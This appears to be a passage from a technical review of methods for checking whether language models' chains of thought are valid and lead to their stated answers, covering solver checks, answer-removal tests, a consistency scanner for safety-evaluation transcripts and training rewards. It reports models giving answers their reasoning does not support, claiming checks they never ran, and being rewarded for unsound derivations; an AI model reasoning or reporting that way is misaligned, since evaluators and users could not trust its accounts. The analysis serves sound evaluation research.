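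### Human-written derivations

Failed checks are strong evidence of bad reasoning only if careful human reasoning rarely fails them. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (October 2026) tests this on P-FOLIO, a dataset of logic problems in which people wrote out their derivations and cited the premises behind each step. A language model, o3-mini, translated the steps into formulas, and Z3 checked each one against its cited premises alone. The model was instructed to keep any mistakes in the translation, so that a wrong step would produce an equally wrong formula.

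Only 202 of the 386 derivations (52.3%) met all the criteria. The derivations contained 1,514 steps, of which the solver could check 1,305. It found that 230 did not follow from their cited premises.

Most of these failures came from incomplete citations. When the solver received all the premises in the problem, 191 of the 230 steps passed. In one case, the conclusion was that some German politician had belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The writer cited the premise that Heinrich Schmidt belonged to both but left out the premise that he was a German politician.

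A manual check of the other 39 steps found 21 errors of human reasoning, 11 translation errors and 7 errors in the formulas supplied with the dataset. One of the human errors began with the premise that a Harry Styles song did not have all three of these properties: it is classical music, Max listens to it, and it is from the 12th century. The writer concluded that the song was not from the 12th century, which does not follow because the song could instead lack one of the other two properties.

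Confirmed human errors account for 21 of the 230 failures, or 9%. The true share could be higher, because the second check accepts any claim that the problem entails, however poor the reason given for it, and nobody examined the 191 recovered steps by hand. Still, treating every failure as an invalid inference would have misclassified many of them.

### Translation errors

A faulty translation can make a correct step fail. One P-FOLIO premise states that Wildfeed exists as an unannounced program, and the writer correctly concludes that Wildfeed is a program. The dataset's formula treats "Wildfeed" as a property, while o3-mini translated it as the name of an individual. Because of this mismatch, the solver can't derive the conclusion from the premise, and the step fails.

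The formulas supplied with a dataset can be wrong too. Another premise describes Bob as a businessman, but its formula encodes only that he is a business person, so the step "Bob is a businessman" fails even though it repeats the premise. Such errors are common. In 354 of the 763 P-FOLIO problems with a true-or-false label and readable formulas, the premises did not entail the labelled answer. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* excluded these problems from the main test, so the 52.3% pass rate comes from the cleaner part of the dataset.

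Translation errors can also make a bad step pass. A manual audit of 50 randomly chosen steps that had passed found 46 faithful translations. Three others made a stronger claim than the original sentence, for example by reading "or" as "one or the other but not both". A stronger claim is harder to prove, so this error alone does not make a bad step pass, but the stronger claim can support later steps that the original sentence would not. The fourth changed the meaning and may have produced a misleading pass. Given the small sample, the true rate of faithful translation could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%.

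A solver makes different mistakes from a language model that judges the step directly. Its calculation is reliable, but it may prove the wrong statement if the step is mistranslated into logic. This risk is much lower for simple arithmetic, because a step like "12 × 8 = 86" is nearly a formula already, and a solver would reject it every time.

### Checking while the model reasons

VeriCoT waits for a complete chain. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step as the model writes it, and make the model try again when a step fails. The model has to write every step in three parts: the premises it uses, an explanation containing any background assumptions, and a conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates the parts into formulas, and Z3 uses refutation to test whether the premises and assumptions entail the conclusion. The step then receives a score:

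score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the problem, the assumptions are acceptable, and the premises and assumptions can all be true together. Otherwise it is 0. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, and 0 if the premises entail the opposite or the translation is unusable. If the solver proves neither the conclusion nor its opposite, the step gets partial credit. Hu and colleagues justify this by pointing to steps that are too hard for the solver, but unsupported conclusions seem to get partial credit too.

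The system accepts a step if it scores at least 0.8 and the chain's average stays at or above 0.5. Otherwise, it returns the error report to the model and asks for a new step. After two failed attempts, it accepts the better one, so finished chains can still contain steps that failed.

Hu and colleagues tested seven small or older models on eight datasets. The table gives average percentages without and with the system.

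| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with every step verified | Unverified steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0 → 81.1 | 19.4 → 27.3 | 62.7 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 → 78.5 | 21.5 → 46.6 | 37.3 → 19.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5 → 70.4 | 26.1 → 39.7 | 38.3 → 25.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 → 56.8 | 9.2 → 32.8 | 41.7 → 18.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6 → 52.8 | 18.4 → 29.8 | 37.9 → 24.8 |
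| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3 → 70.6 | 16.3 → 35.5 | 47.4 → 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.0 → 75.1 | 23.8 → 41.4 | 42.1 → 26.9 |

The share of verified steps was bound to rise, because the system uses the same check to select steps and later to score them. Accuracy is a more independent measure, and it improved by less than five points for every model except GPT-4o-mini.

The solver may account for little of those gains. On SARA, GPT-4o-mini answered 60.3% of questions correctly on its own, 71.0% when the score used only fidelity, and 73.2% with the full score. Llama 3.1 8B went from 52.9% to 64.0% with fidelity alone and 63.6% with the full score. Most of the improvement therefore did not require testing entailment. The solver's contribution was a higher share of verified steps.

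Verification and accuracy can even move in opposite directions. On LogiQA, a set of reading-comprehension problems, the share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that were unverified fell from 46% to 16%, while its accuracy dropped from 62% to 55%. Hu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of failed steps followed by corrections, so that it could backtrack without the solver. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 68%, but about 44% of its steps were unverified, slightly more than before the training.

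### Can invented premises make any step valid?

The main objection to premise generation is that, as with enthymemes, almost any claim follows once the right premise is added. The consistency test does little to prevent this, because a step that contradicts nothing established so far can serve as its own premise. Whether an unsupported step passes therefore depends on which premises the language model generates and which ones the judge accepts.

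The danger is that a model could support the "at most 15" claim by proposing the premise "Charlie is at most 15 in 2023", which contradicts nothing established so far and entails the step. Only a judge who knew how ages work could reject it.

A premise that repeats the step is harmless when the question or document contains it, as with Charlie's year of birth, but it is a problem when the premise is supposed to come from common sense. In the SARA example about agricultural labour, one step claims that a section of the tax code covers all agricultural labour. *VeriCoT* supports this claim with a "commonsense" premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour. The premise has the same formula as this part of the step. It should also come from the statute rather than common sense, because the statute determines who is covered.

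In practice, the models do not invent premises for everything. More than half of the chains failed on every dataset, and "ungrounded" was the most common reason. The instructions ask for premises from the context or common sense, and the model often fails to find any that work. A different model might invent more premises, though.

The developers' reply to the objection is the fifth stage, in which another language model judges the premises. They report these results:

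| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document premises that the source supports | 96.4% | 87.3% | 93.5% |
| Commonsense premises that are acceptable | 90.5% | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| Commonsense premises that the step needs | 77.4% | 81.1% | 77.0% |

These figures are encouraging, but they come from language models, and *VeriCoT* does not compare them with human judgements. Even if they are accurate, about one in six commonsense premises on SARA was unacceptable. If three premises each had an independent 84% chance of being acceptable, all three would be acceptable only 59% of the time.

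The judge may also miss what several premises imply together. One BioASQ question is whether connexin hemichannels (pores in cell membranes) can deliver drugs. The first version of the chain failed because it concluded that large therapeutic molecules can get through these channels, even though its premises were that only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons can enter and that large therapeutic molecules are heavier than that.

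The revised version passed even though its premises contain the same conflict. They state that large molecules can enter a channel called Cx43, that Cx43 is a connexin hemichannel, and again that nothing above 1,000 daltons can enter such a hemichannel. Together, the formulas imply that if a Cx43 channel exists, large molecules do not. The solver finds no contradiction because no formula asserts that a large molecule exists. Each premise might look reasonable to a judge who considered it separately.

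Judging the premises is still easier than judging the whole chain, because the judge only has to decide whether a document supports one short statement at a time. A person can also read the list of premises and disagree with the judge. This works best when the premises come from a document they can be checked against. When they come from common sense, the verdict again depends on a language model.

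Other systems face the same difficulty. In an example from *Safin-1.5* (2026), the solver has to get from "Harry is smarter" to "Harry is smarter than before", and a language model must approve that link before the proof can continue. In LogicTrack, the model under test writes its own background assumptions. It is told not to use them to fill logical gaps, but the consistency judge is told to be lenient and flag only direct, unambiguous conflicts, so the judge could miss an assumption that merely lacks support.

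A stricter approach is to limit each step to the support it cites. *Prove What You Can* (2026) translates only a claim and its cited supports, then tests whether the claim follows from them. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) goes further and has the model write its own formulas. Each step must list fewer than five premises or earlier steps, draw one new conclusion and name the rule of inference. This leaves much less room for invented premises, and it suits logic problems that state all their premises. It would probably reject nearly all ordinary chains about medicine or tax law, given the pass rates of 2.9% and 0.6% without generated premises.

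## Testing whether the chain leads to the stated answer

Both steps of variant B of the pencil chain pass the checks described so far, but the model then gives the wrong answer, 66. Treating "the answer is 66" as a third step would catch this error only because 66 is wrong. A correct answer would pass whatever the chain contained, because the question itself entails it. Checking whether the chain leads to the answer therefore requires a separate test.

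### The answer-removal test

The grader deletes the stated answer, asks a judge which answer the remaining text leads to, and compares the two. The judge can be a person or a language model, and may reply that the text is inconclusive. For variant B, the judge reads "12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 20 = 76" and picks 76, which does not match the deleted 66. The grader has to delete the stated answer because a judge who saw it might copy it, even if it was wrong.

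The test doesn't require the correct answer, so it works on questions that nobody has solved. It also doesn't measure the quality of the steps. If a chain multiplies 12 by 8 to get 86, subtracts 20 and answers 66, the judge also gets 66 and the chain passes. Variant A also passes if the grader leaves its last step intact, as do other chains that reach a correct answer through invalid steps.

A judge who sees the question may solve it instead of reading the chain. The test will then tend to pass correct answers that the chain doesn't support and fail wrong answers that it does support.

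### Results in six languages

In December 2025, Ovalle and colleagues applied the test to 66,615 chains from six Llama and Qwen models, counting Qwen3-32B with and without extended reasoning as two models. The chains answer multiple-choice questions about history, politics and general facts in six languages. The model Command-R+ translated the non-English chains into English. The judge was Llama-4-Scout, one of the tested models. The researchers gave it the question and the options along with each chain, and instructed it to infer which option the chain most likely supported.

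The trace inconsistency rate is the share of chains that fail the test, including those the judge finds inconclusive. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the six models.

| Language | All chains | Chains with correct answers | Chains with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9–3.1% | 0.6–2.0% | 3.4–12.9% |
| Spanish | 1.7–4.2% | 0.7–2.4% | 8.1–17.1% |
| Ukrainian | 2.3–4.9% | 0.7–1.9% | 9.0–20.6% |
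| Arabic | 3.2–6.1% | 0.9–2.1% | 13.3–21.8% |
| Hindi | 3.2–8.0% | 1.0–2.7% | 11.6–27.0% |
| Korean | 8.5–13.3% | 6.3–8.9% | 18.0–28.1% |

Ovalle and colleagues conclude that chains in non-Latin scripts are at least twice as inconsistent as those in Latin scripts, but among correct answers only Korean stands out. Ukrainian, Arabic and Hindi are about level with English and Spanish, while the Korean rate is between five and eight points above the English one for every model. This could reflect a real weakness in the models' reasoning in Korean, or it could reflect poor translation from Korean, which would affect every model in the same way. The translation check covered 30 Spanish chains, two of which had errors, and no Korean ones.

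The higher rates among wrong answers are partly mechanical. Suppose 87% of chains lead to the correct option, and 1% of the time the model slips and states another option at random. Every slip after a chain that leads to the correct option produces a wrong answer. Mismatches would then make up about 7% of the wrong answers and only about 0.05% of the correct ones. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that inconsistency among wrong answers may reflect the model's uncertainty, but a constant rate of slips would also produce a large gap, and so would a judge that solved the questions itself.

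A chain can be inconsistent without contradicting its answer. In one Korean example, the task was to estimate what share of the world's population lived in poorer countries in 1997. The chain ended with 40% or 55% as possible answers and a note that more data was necessary, and the judge found it inconclusive. The highest Korean inconsistency rate, 13.3%, includes chains like this one, although Ovalle and colleagues describe it as one response in eight contradicting its answer.

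The judge is the weakest part of the study. It chose the same answer as two human annotators on 15 of the 24 chains where they had agreed with each other (62.5%, or 0.53 after correction for chance). With so few chains, the true agreement could plausibly be from 43% to 79%.

The judge disagrees with people on more than a third of the 24 chains, which is hard to reconcile with the low inconsistency rates in the table. If the judge also matches the stated answer on 97% of chains, people must often disagree with the stated answer. Either the 24 chains were unusually difficult, or human judges would have found far more inconsistency.

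In one published example, the judge's answer contradicts its own explanation, which is the kind of error it was looking for. The question is where the population has grown fastest. Option A describes Africa as having the lowest economic growth, and option D describes it as having steady growth. The chain rejects A and settles on D. The judge correctly explains that the chain attributes significant growth to Africa, but then returns A.

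### Correct steps followed by a wrong answer

In formal logic, a program can extract the value reached in the last step and compare it with the stated answer, so the comparison does not depend on a judge. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, April 2026) introduced such a test, the Novel Operator Test. Each problem defines a logical operator by a truth table, and the model must evaluate an expression that applies the operator several times. Some operators have invented names, so that a model cannot rely on familiar associations. "BLIF", for example, gives True only when its first input is true and its second is false. If A is true, B is false and C is true, then (A BLIF B) BLIF C takes two steps: A BLIF B is True, and True BLIF True is False. The number of operations is the problem's depth.

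At depth 7, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on 450 problems. In all 31, the steps are correct and end in True but the declared answer is False, which makes them natural examples of variant B.

Rao and colleagues then gave each of the 31 chains to a model in a new conversation and asked what value the last step had computed. Claude gave the right value for all 31 and GPT-4o for 30. The chains are therefore clear enough for a reader to use, although identifying the last value is easier than judging where a whole argument leads.

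They describe the chains as "faithful and correct". The chains are correct, but they aren't faithful in the plain sense of the word. A chain that ends in True cannot fully reflect the computation that produced the answer False, because it leaves out whatever happened between the last step and the answer.

A separate run used a different random seed to generate new problems and covered six of the nine operators. Claude made 34 errors on 300 problems, and in each one it again answered False after steps that ended in True. When prompted to look up each step in the truth table, it made no errors.

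The lookup itself probably didn't cause the improvement, since the steps were already correct. The new prompt also ended with the line "Final answer (True or False):", whereas the standard prompt told the model to answer with only True or False. Claude wrote out its reasoning anyway, so its answer had no fixed place in the text. Marking a place for the answer may have been enough to remove the errors. Rao and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and a labelled final answer, but on GPT-4o, which was not making these errors at depth 7.

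They call the mismatch "structural" and trace it to autoregressive generation, in which the model writes one piece of text at a time, each based on what came before. Part of the evidence comes from reruns at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The mismatch appeared in 57 of 900 attempts at temperature 0, 53 at 0.5 and 51 at 1. Among the 31 problems that had originally gone wrong, it recurred 46% of the time at temperature 0.

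A recurrence of 46% is about seven times the overall rate of 6%, so some problems are clearly more likely to cause the errors than others. But the model also got the same problems right more than half the time, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. These figures suggest that the tendency to make the errors depends on the problem, but that chance plays a large part in any one attempt.

These results do not support the broader claim about autoregressive generation. GPT-4o and o3-mini also generate text one token at a time, and both answered every depth-7 problem correctly. Claude made only five errors at depth 8, although the chains are longer. Rao and colleagues suggest that depth 7 is a threshold beyond which the model becomes more cautious, but they did not test this. The pattern extends beyond repeated use of a single operator, since 17 of Claude's 19 errors on expressions with mixed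 operators were of the same kind.

### Chains that never reach the number

Variant B's chain leads to a different answer from the one stated, but some chains don't lead to any answer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found many such chains by asking models to count identical items, such as a long row of "a"s separated by commas.

Most models count exactly up to some length and then fail abruptly. Across 205 models, the median limit was 50 items. Written reasoning helps little. In 77 models that could run with or without it, the median change in the limit was zero. Because the items are identical, a model that writes "40" partway through has no way to mark which item was the fortieth.

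Dai and Fan retrieved 1,728 chains and, with help from a language model, classified all 697 with a wrong answer. In 434 of them (62%), the answer cannot be derived from the visible reasoning. Some of these chains describe a counting method without carrying it out, and others contradict their answer or "verify" a number that appeared before any counting began. One model, given 37 items, wrote that multiple checks had confirmed a count of 36, but its chain contains no checks.

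The 434 also include chains that stop before they are finished, which is a different fault from contradicting an answer. A second classification, by type of failure, places only 104 of the 697 chains in the group whose answers are detached from their reasoning, so at least 330 of the 434 must belong to other groups. Those groups include chains that keep listing items long past the real end of the row and chains that run out of space by repeating checks. The 62% rate also can't be applied to ordinary use, because the sample deliberately includes rows too long for the models to count.

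Correct answers can also lack support. Dai and Fan examined 80 correct answers for rows longer than the model's usual limit, and 30 of the chains contained no actual count. One model stopped counting at 93 and wrote that it would "settle on 198", which was correct. A grader who deleted the 198 could not derive it from the counting.

The chain doesn't show how the model got 198. Dai and Fan conclude that the model had the count available without writing out the counting. That is plausible for such an unusual exact answer, though a sample of only correct answers will also include some lucky guesses.

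### Scanning transcripts from safety evaluations

The tests above suit questions with a short, definite answer. Safety evaluations, which test models for behaviour such as deception or seeking power, often ask for advice or a decision instead. Evaluators may read the chain as evidence of why the model gave its answer, so a chain that doesn't lead to that answer would undermine their conclusions.

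Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, built a scanner for such transcripts in July 2026. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the chain and the answer together and looks for six faults:

- Absent reasoning: the text does not engage with the question.
- Contradictory reasoning: the chain argues for incompatible conclusions.
- Apparent confusion: the chain is incoherent and builds towards no conclusion.
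- Reasoning reversal: the chain concludes one thing and the answer another, as in variant B.
- Reasoning abandonment: the answer ignores specific points that the chain raised.
- Perfunctory reasoning: the chain is too thin to have plausibly produced the answer.

The scanner can handle open-ended answers, but because it sees the answer from the start, it may read a connection into the chain that a judge in an answer-removal test would not find.

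Santano applied it to three models on several sets of tasks, including MORU and SAD. MORU consists of open-ended moral questions about unfamiliar beings. SAD consists of multiple-choice questions about the model itself and its situation. In one part of SAD, the model reads a text and picks which stage of its own development the text would come from.

| Model | MORU: open-ended moral questions | SAD: stage of development |
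|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.9% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10% | 7% |

On SAD's other two parts, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 17% for questions about influence and 12% for questions about whether a text came from testing or real use. The rate for gpt-oss-120b stayed between 2% and 7% across all three parts. In a third evaluation, where a model working for a simulated company can resort to blackmail, every model's rate was 0%, but the evaluation had only one scenario.

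Santano suggests that the multiple-choice format tends to make models' reasoning a formality. The results for DeepSeek and Gemini fit this explanation, but those for gpt-oss-120b show the opposite pattern.

The two most common faults in the flagged transcripts were perfunctory and absent reasoning. Reversals were less frequent, and most of the flagged transcripts do not resemble variant B. In one flagged DeepSeek transcript, the reasoning field is empty and the model answers only "No". It is useful to know that the evaluator has no chain to interpret, but this is not a mismatch between a chain and an answer.

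Some flags are doubtful. In a MORU transcript, gpt-oss-120b's chain of thought covers whether to advise a drilling team that might kill organisms near its site. The chain ends with a plan for "a brief refusal", and the final answer is a brief refusal. The scanner reported abandonment because the chain had also mentioned a neutral statement as an option.

Santano validated the scanner on 60 transcripts and made most of the inconsistent ones by editing a real chain or answer by hand. When the scanner reported an inconsistency, it was right 96% of the time, and it found 71% of the inconsistencies. It missed all five chains with contradictory reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same instructions, was right 73% of the time and found 63% of the inconsistencies, so the reported rates depend on the judge. All 60 transcripts came from one evaluation and one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the scanner's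 accuracy on Gemini's much shorter reasoning is unknown.

### When the provider shows only a summary

Gemini's reasoning appears short in these transcripts because Google returns only a summary of the chain. OpenAI also summarizes GPT-5.4's reasoning, and provides the summary only if the user requests it. Santano received no reasoning from GPT-5.4 under the default settings and had to leave it out of the results.

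A summary can remove the details needed for the comparison. Suppose a provider summarises a pencil chain as "Worked out the number sold, then subtracted the returns", and the stated answer is 66. A judge can't tell from this summary whether the full chain is variant B, whose steps lead to 76, or the chain that goes from 86 to 66, whose steps support the answer. A judge who sees the question can work out 76 and report a mismatch, but that tests the judge's own arithmetic.

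One Gemini transcript shows how this affects a verdict. Gemini was given the text of a software build file and asked which stage of development it came from. The summary first favours pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. According to its last paragraph, though, the wording of the question points to an evaluation. Gemini answered "pretraining", and the scanner reported a reversal with high confidence. The full chain may have returned to pretraining after that point or ended where the summary does, and nobody outside Google can tell which from the transcript.

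A summariser with access to the final answer may also make an inconsistent chain look consistent by filling a gap in the reasoning or omitting an abandoned conclusion.

Summarising may account for part of Gemini's 26%, since perfunctory reasoning was its main fault on that task and summaries omit detail by design. But it can't account for all of it, because the scanner flagged only 1% of Gemini's reasoning on MORU, which was also summarised. In the counting study, Dai and Fan note that some of their chains are providers' paraphrases, so some of the 434 underivable numbers may come from counting that the paraphrases left out.

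### Rewarding consistency during training

Developers who can see the whole chain can reward a model for answers that follow from it. *SAIL-RL* (Shu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores each chain 0 or 1 for logical coherence, for agreement with the image, the question and known facts, and for consistency with the answer. R_think is the average of these three scores.

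The total reward is

R_total = 0.9 × (R_judge × R_think × R_answer) + 0.1 × R_format

R_judge is 1 if the model correctly decided whether the question needed reasoning. R_answer is for a correct answer, and R_format is for a correctly formatted one.

The instructions for the consistency score separate it from step validity. If the chain claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and the answer is 3, the judge should call them consistent. But the judge sees the chain and the answer together, so this is not an answer-removal test. A model could get a high consistency score by restating its answer at the end of any chain, and only the other two scores would discourage this.

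In the pencil problem, assuming full marks for format and for the decision to reason, the clean chain scores 1. Variant A scores 0.7 if it loses only the coherence score. Variant B and the consistent chain from 86 to 66 both score 0.1, because their wrong answers reduce the product to zero. The coherence score therefore affects the total only when the answer is correct, so it does not train the model to prefer a wrong answer that its chain supports over variant B.

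Shu and colleagues report that consistency stayed nearly perfect during training with this reward, but declined in the later stages of training with a reward for answers alone. The decline agrees with the loss of sufficiency that Yu and colleagues saw on many of their puzzles. The near-perfect score is less impressive if the judge that gave the reward during training also measured consistency.

Accuracy rose modestly when R_think was added to the reward for answers.

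| Test | Reward for answers alone | With R_think |
|---|---|---|
| WeMath | 55.0% | 58.2% |
| LogicVista | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| MathVision | 47.3% | 49.4% |
| DynaMath | 36.7% | 38.3% |

These gains come from all three scores together. The experiment that came closest to isolating consistency raised the weight of its score from one third to one half, which changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points on any of three tests.

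## Correct answers reached through invalid derivations

Variant A of the pencil chain reaches the correct answer through two wrong equations. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected solutions of this kind in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* and sorted them by how they reached the correct answer.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with a reward for correct answers only. The model then attempted 170 problems four times each. The problems came from three sets of competition problems (MATH500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024) and from the olympiad-level OlympiadBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of error types. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then judged the solutions and refined the list.

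| Type of false positive | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero; x turns out to be 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | Sees that n² + n is even for 1, 2 and 3, and declares it even for every n |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writes x = 1003 after some confused working that does not lead there |
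| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which happens to be true |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x |

One solution can contain several of these faults. In a published example, the problem is to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy an equation. The model tries two pairs that fail, then writes down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without explaining how it found it. Guessing a pair would be fine if the model then checked it for every n, but it checks only n = 1. While arguing that no other pair exists, it also replaces f(f(n)) with n² instead of n, but this error doesn't affect the answer.

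### Errors that cannot change the answer

In the absolute-value example, taking the absolute value removes the sign, so a sign error doesn't affect the answer. An error in a check the model performs after reaching the answer is just as harmless. Neglected preconditions are similar. The missing check would have succeeded, so omitting it didn't affect the answer on that problem, but the same habit would produce errors on a problem where x can be zero.

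When a derivation overgeneralises or relies on an unverified assumption, a proof could fill the gap because the unproved claim is true. A proof can't repair a numerical coincidence, because the method itself is wrong. For example, suppose a question asks for the sum of a probability's numerator and denominator, and a model calculates 9/20 when the correct probability is 7/22. Both sums are 29, so the model's answer is correct and follows from its chain of thought, even though the calculation is wrong.

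A miracle step lacks even that, so it is the one type an answer-removal test should catch, as long as the grader removes every copy of the answer.

Variant A is hard to classify. Mang and colleagues instructed Gemini to label errors that cancel as outcome irrelevance, but such errors can still affect the answer. In Variant A, the wrong product would have changed it if the subtraction had been correct. Variant A also resembles their example of a miracle step, in which the model solves an equation to get x = −827 and writes x = 73 on the next line. The text doesn't show whether 76 came from a second error that happened to cancel the first or from an answer the model already had.

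### Where miracle steps come from

Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could produce the answers without reasoning. They had it output only a final answer and collected its top 64 candidates using beam search, which keeps the most probable partial outputs during generation. The correct answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. It was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other false positives.

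They conclude that memorisation during pretraining probably contributes significantly. The competition problems are not simple, since the model solves fewer than 20% of them on a single attempt even when it reasons. The answers are also hard to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time, and some OlympiadBench answers are formulas or functions.

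These arguments count against blind guessing, but much less against rough calculation from the numbers in the question. Mang and colleagues published partial candidate lists for three AIME problems, and two look like the results of such calculation.

One problem asks how many stack sizes up to 2024 allow the second player to win a token-removal game. The answer is 809, which is about two fifths of 2024. The other candidates include 1012, 1350, 675, 506 and 404, which are roughly a half, two thirds, a third, a quarter and a fifth of 2024. Another problem involves a circle of radius 13 and has the answer 468, and 12 of its 13 published candidates are multiples of 13. A model could also have memorised 809 or 468, but that would not explain the other candidates in either list.

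The gap between 83% and 63% is consistent with memorisation, because a model that has memorised an answer can jump to it when its derivation fails. It is equally consistent with the model making a good estimate of the answer. The gap is also uncertain, because the 83% is based on at most 21 problems if the probe used the miracle-step solutions counted in the table. Mang and colleagues call the link to memorisation correlational.

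Problems written after a model's training would separate the explanations better. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after training with answer rewards. The base model caught up as the number of attempts grew when only answers counted, but it stayed behind on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 when a judge model also had to accept the chain of thought. AIME 2025 was released after the model's training data ended, so memorized answers cannot explain any correct answers reached through flawed reasoning on that exam. Lucky guesses can still explain many of them, because the model had up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

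Some changes to a model's input can also make its chain of thought unsound without changing the final answer.

### How common false positives are

Mang and colleagues trained a second version of the model with a reward for sound derivations, and their annotators also labelled correct solutions from that version. The table combines results from both versions.

| Problem set | Correct answers | With an unsound derivation | Share |
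|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 316 | 44 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 | 53% |

These shares are high, but they come from a small model and a strict standard that counts every error type in the taxonomy, including errors with no effect on the answer. A person who spots a pattern on the AIME and relies on it without proof would also fail this standard, even though the exam requires only a number.

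To test stronger models, Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions that the answer-trained model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts but never with a sound derivation. Four leading models of 2025 each answered every question once, and people judged the responses.

| Model | False positives among correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 of 29 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 30% |
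| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 26 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48% |

All four models still produce false positives, but the shares are a poor estimate of how often they do so in general. The selection kept only questions that the small model could not solve soundly but had answered correctly through unsound reasoning. Such questions probably lead other models to take shortcuts too. Suppose they make up 10% of an ordinary test, and a model's correct answers are unsound 40% of the time on them and 2% elsewhere. If the model is equally accurate on both kinds of question, about 6% of its correct answers are unsound overall.

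The samples are also small, so GPT-5's true rate on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 31%, and o4-mini's from 30% to 67%. o4-mini tended to write very short solutions, so some of its failures may come from leaving out steps that were in its hidden reasoning, which the annotators could not see.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had to find the last digit of the sum of row 2023 in a triangle of numbers. They listed early values, found that a quantity took the same value at positions 1 and 21, and concluded without proof that it repeats. In another, all four models assumed that four points lie on a line in the order the question lists them. The annotators counted this as an error because the question doesn't give the order, though many readers would make the same assumption.

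Comparable counts for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. One reason is that the usual mathematics benchmarks score only the final answer, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out.

The nearest recent figures are for smaller models and use a different measure. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label 15,282 responses from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Among MATH-500 responses in which GPT-4o detected at least one reasoning failure, models trained for extended reasoning still answered correctly 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. Pham and colleagues' 49.5% is the same kind of figure, from a test set of disputed chains.

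Both give the probability of a correct answer when the chain is flawed. The false-positive rate is the probability of a flawed chain when the answer is correct, and the two can differ widely. Using the 40.8% and assuming that 95% of chains without a detected failure reach a correct answer, flawed chains account for about 5% of correct answers if a tenth of all chains are flawed, and 30% if half are. The 40.8% is also somewhat inflated because one of the seven failures on GPT-4o's list, "lucky guess", requires a correct answer by definition.

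Automatic checking gets harder as correct answers with invalid derivations become rarer. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested whether models could detect misconceptions behind correct answers in schoolwork. Gemini 3 Flash detected 83.6% of them and correctly passed 94.0% of the sound work. If 5% of correct solutions were unsound, only about 42% of the solutions flagged at these rates would be unsound. A larger reasoning budget slightly lowered Gemini's accuracy.

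### What a reward for answers reinforces

Wen and colleagues argue that training on answers alone should still improve reasoning. Let p be the probability that the model writes a correct chain, α the probability of a correct answer after a correct chain, and β the probability of a correct answer after an incorrect one. Their argument concerns a training method that samples a group of solutions to the same question and scores each one against the group:

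advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In a large group, the average advantage is

- (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct chains
- −p(α − β)/σ for incorrect chains

where σ is the standard deviation. As long as α is greater than β, training favours correct chains on average.

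The average advantage for incorrect chains doesn't show how strongly false positives are rewarded. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the average advantage is about +1.5 for correct chains and −0.4 for incorrect ones, but an incorrect chain that reaches the correct answer gets +1.7, the same as a sound solution. In this example, 31% of the rewarded solutions are false positives. On questions like the 32 in the challenge set, where the model has no sound solutions, every rewarded solution is a false positive.

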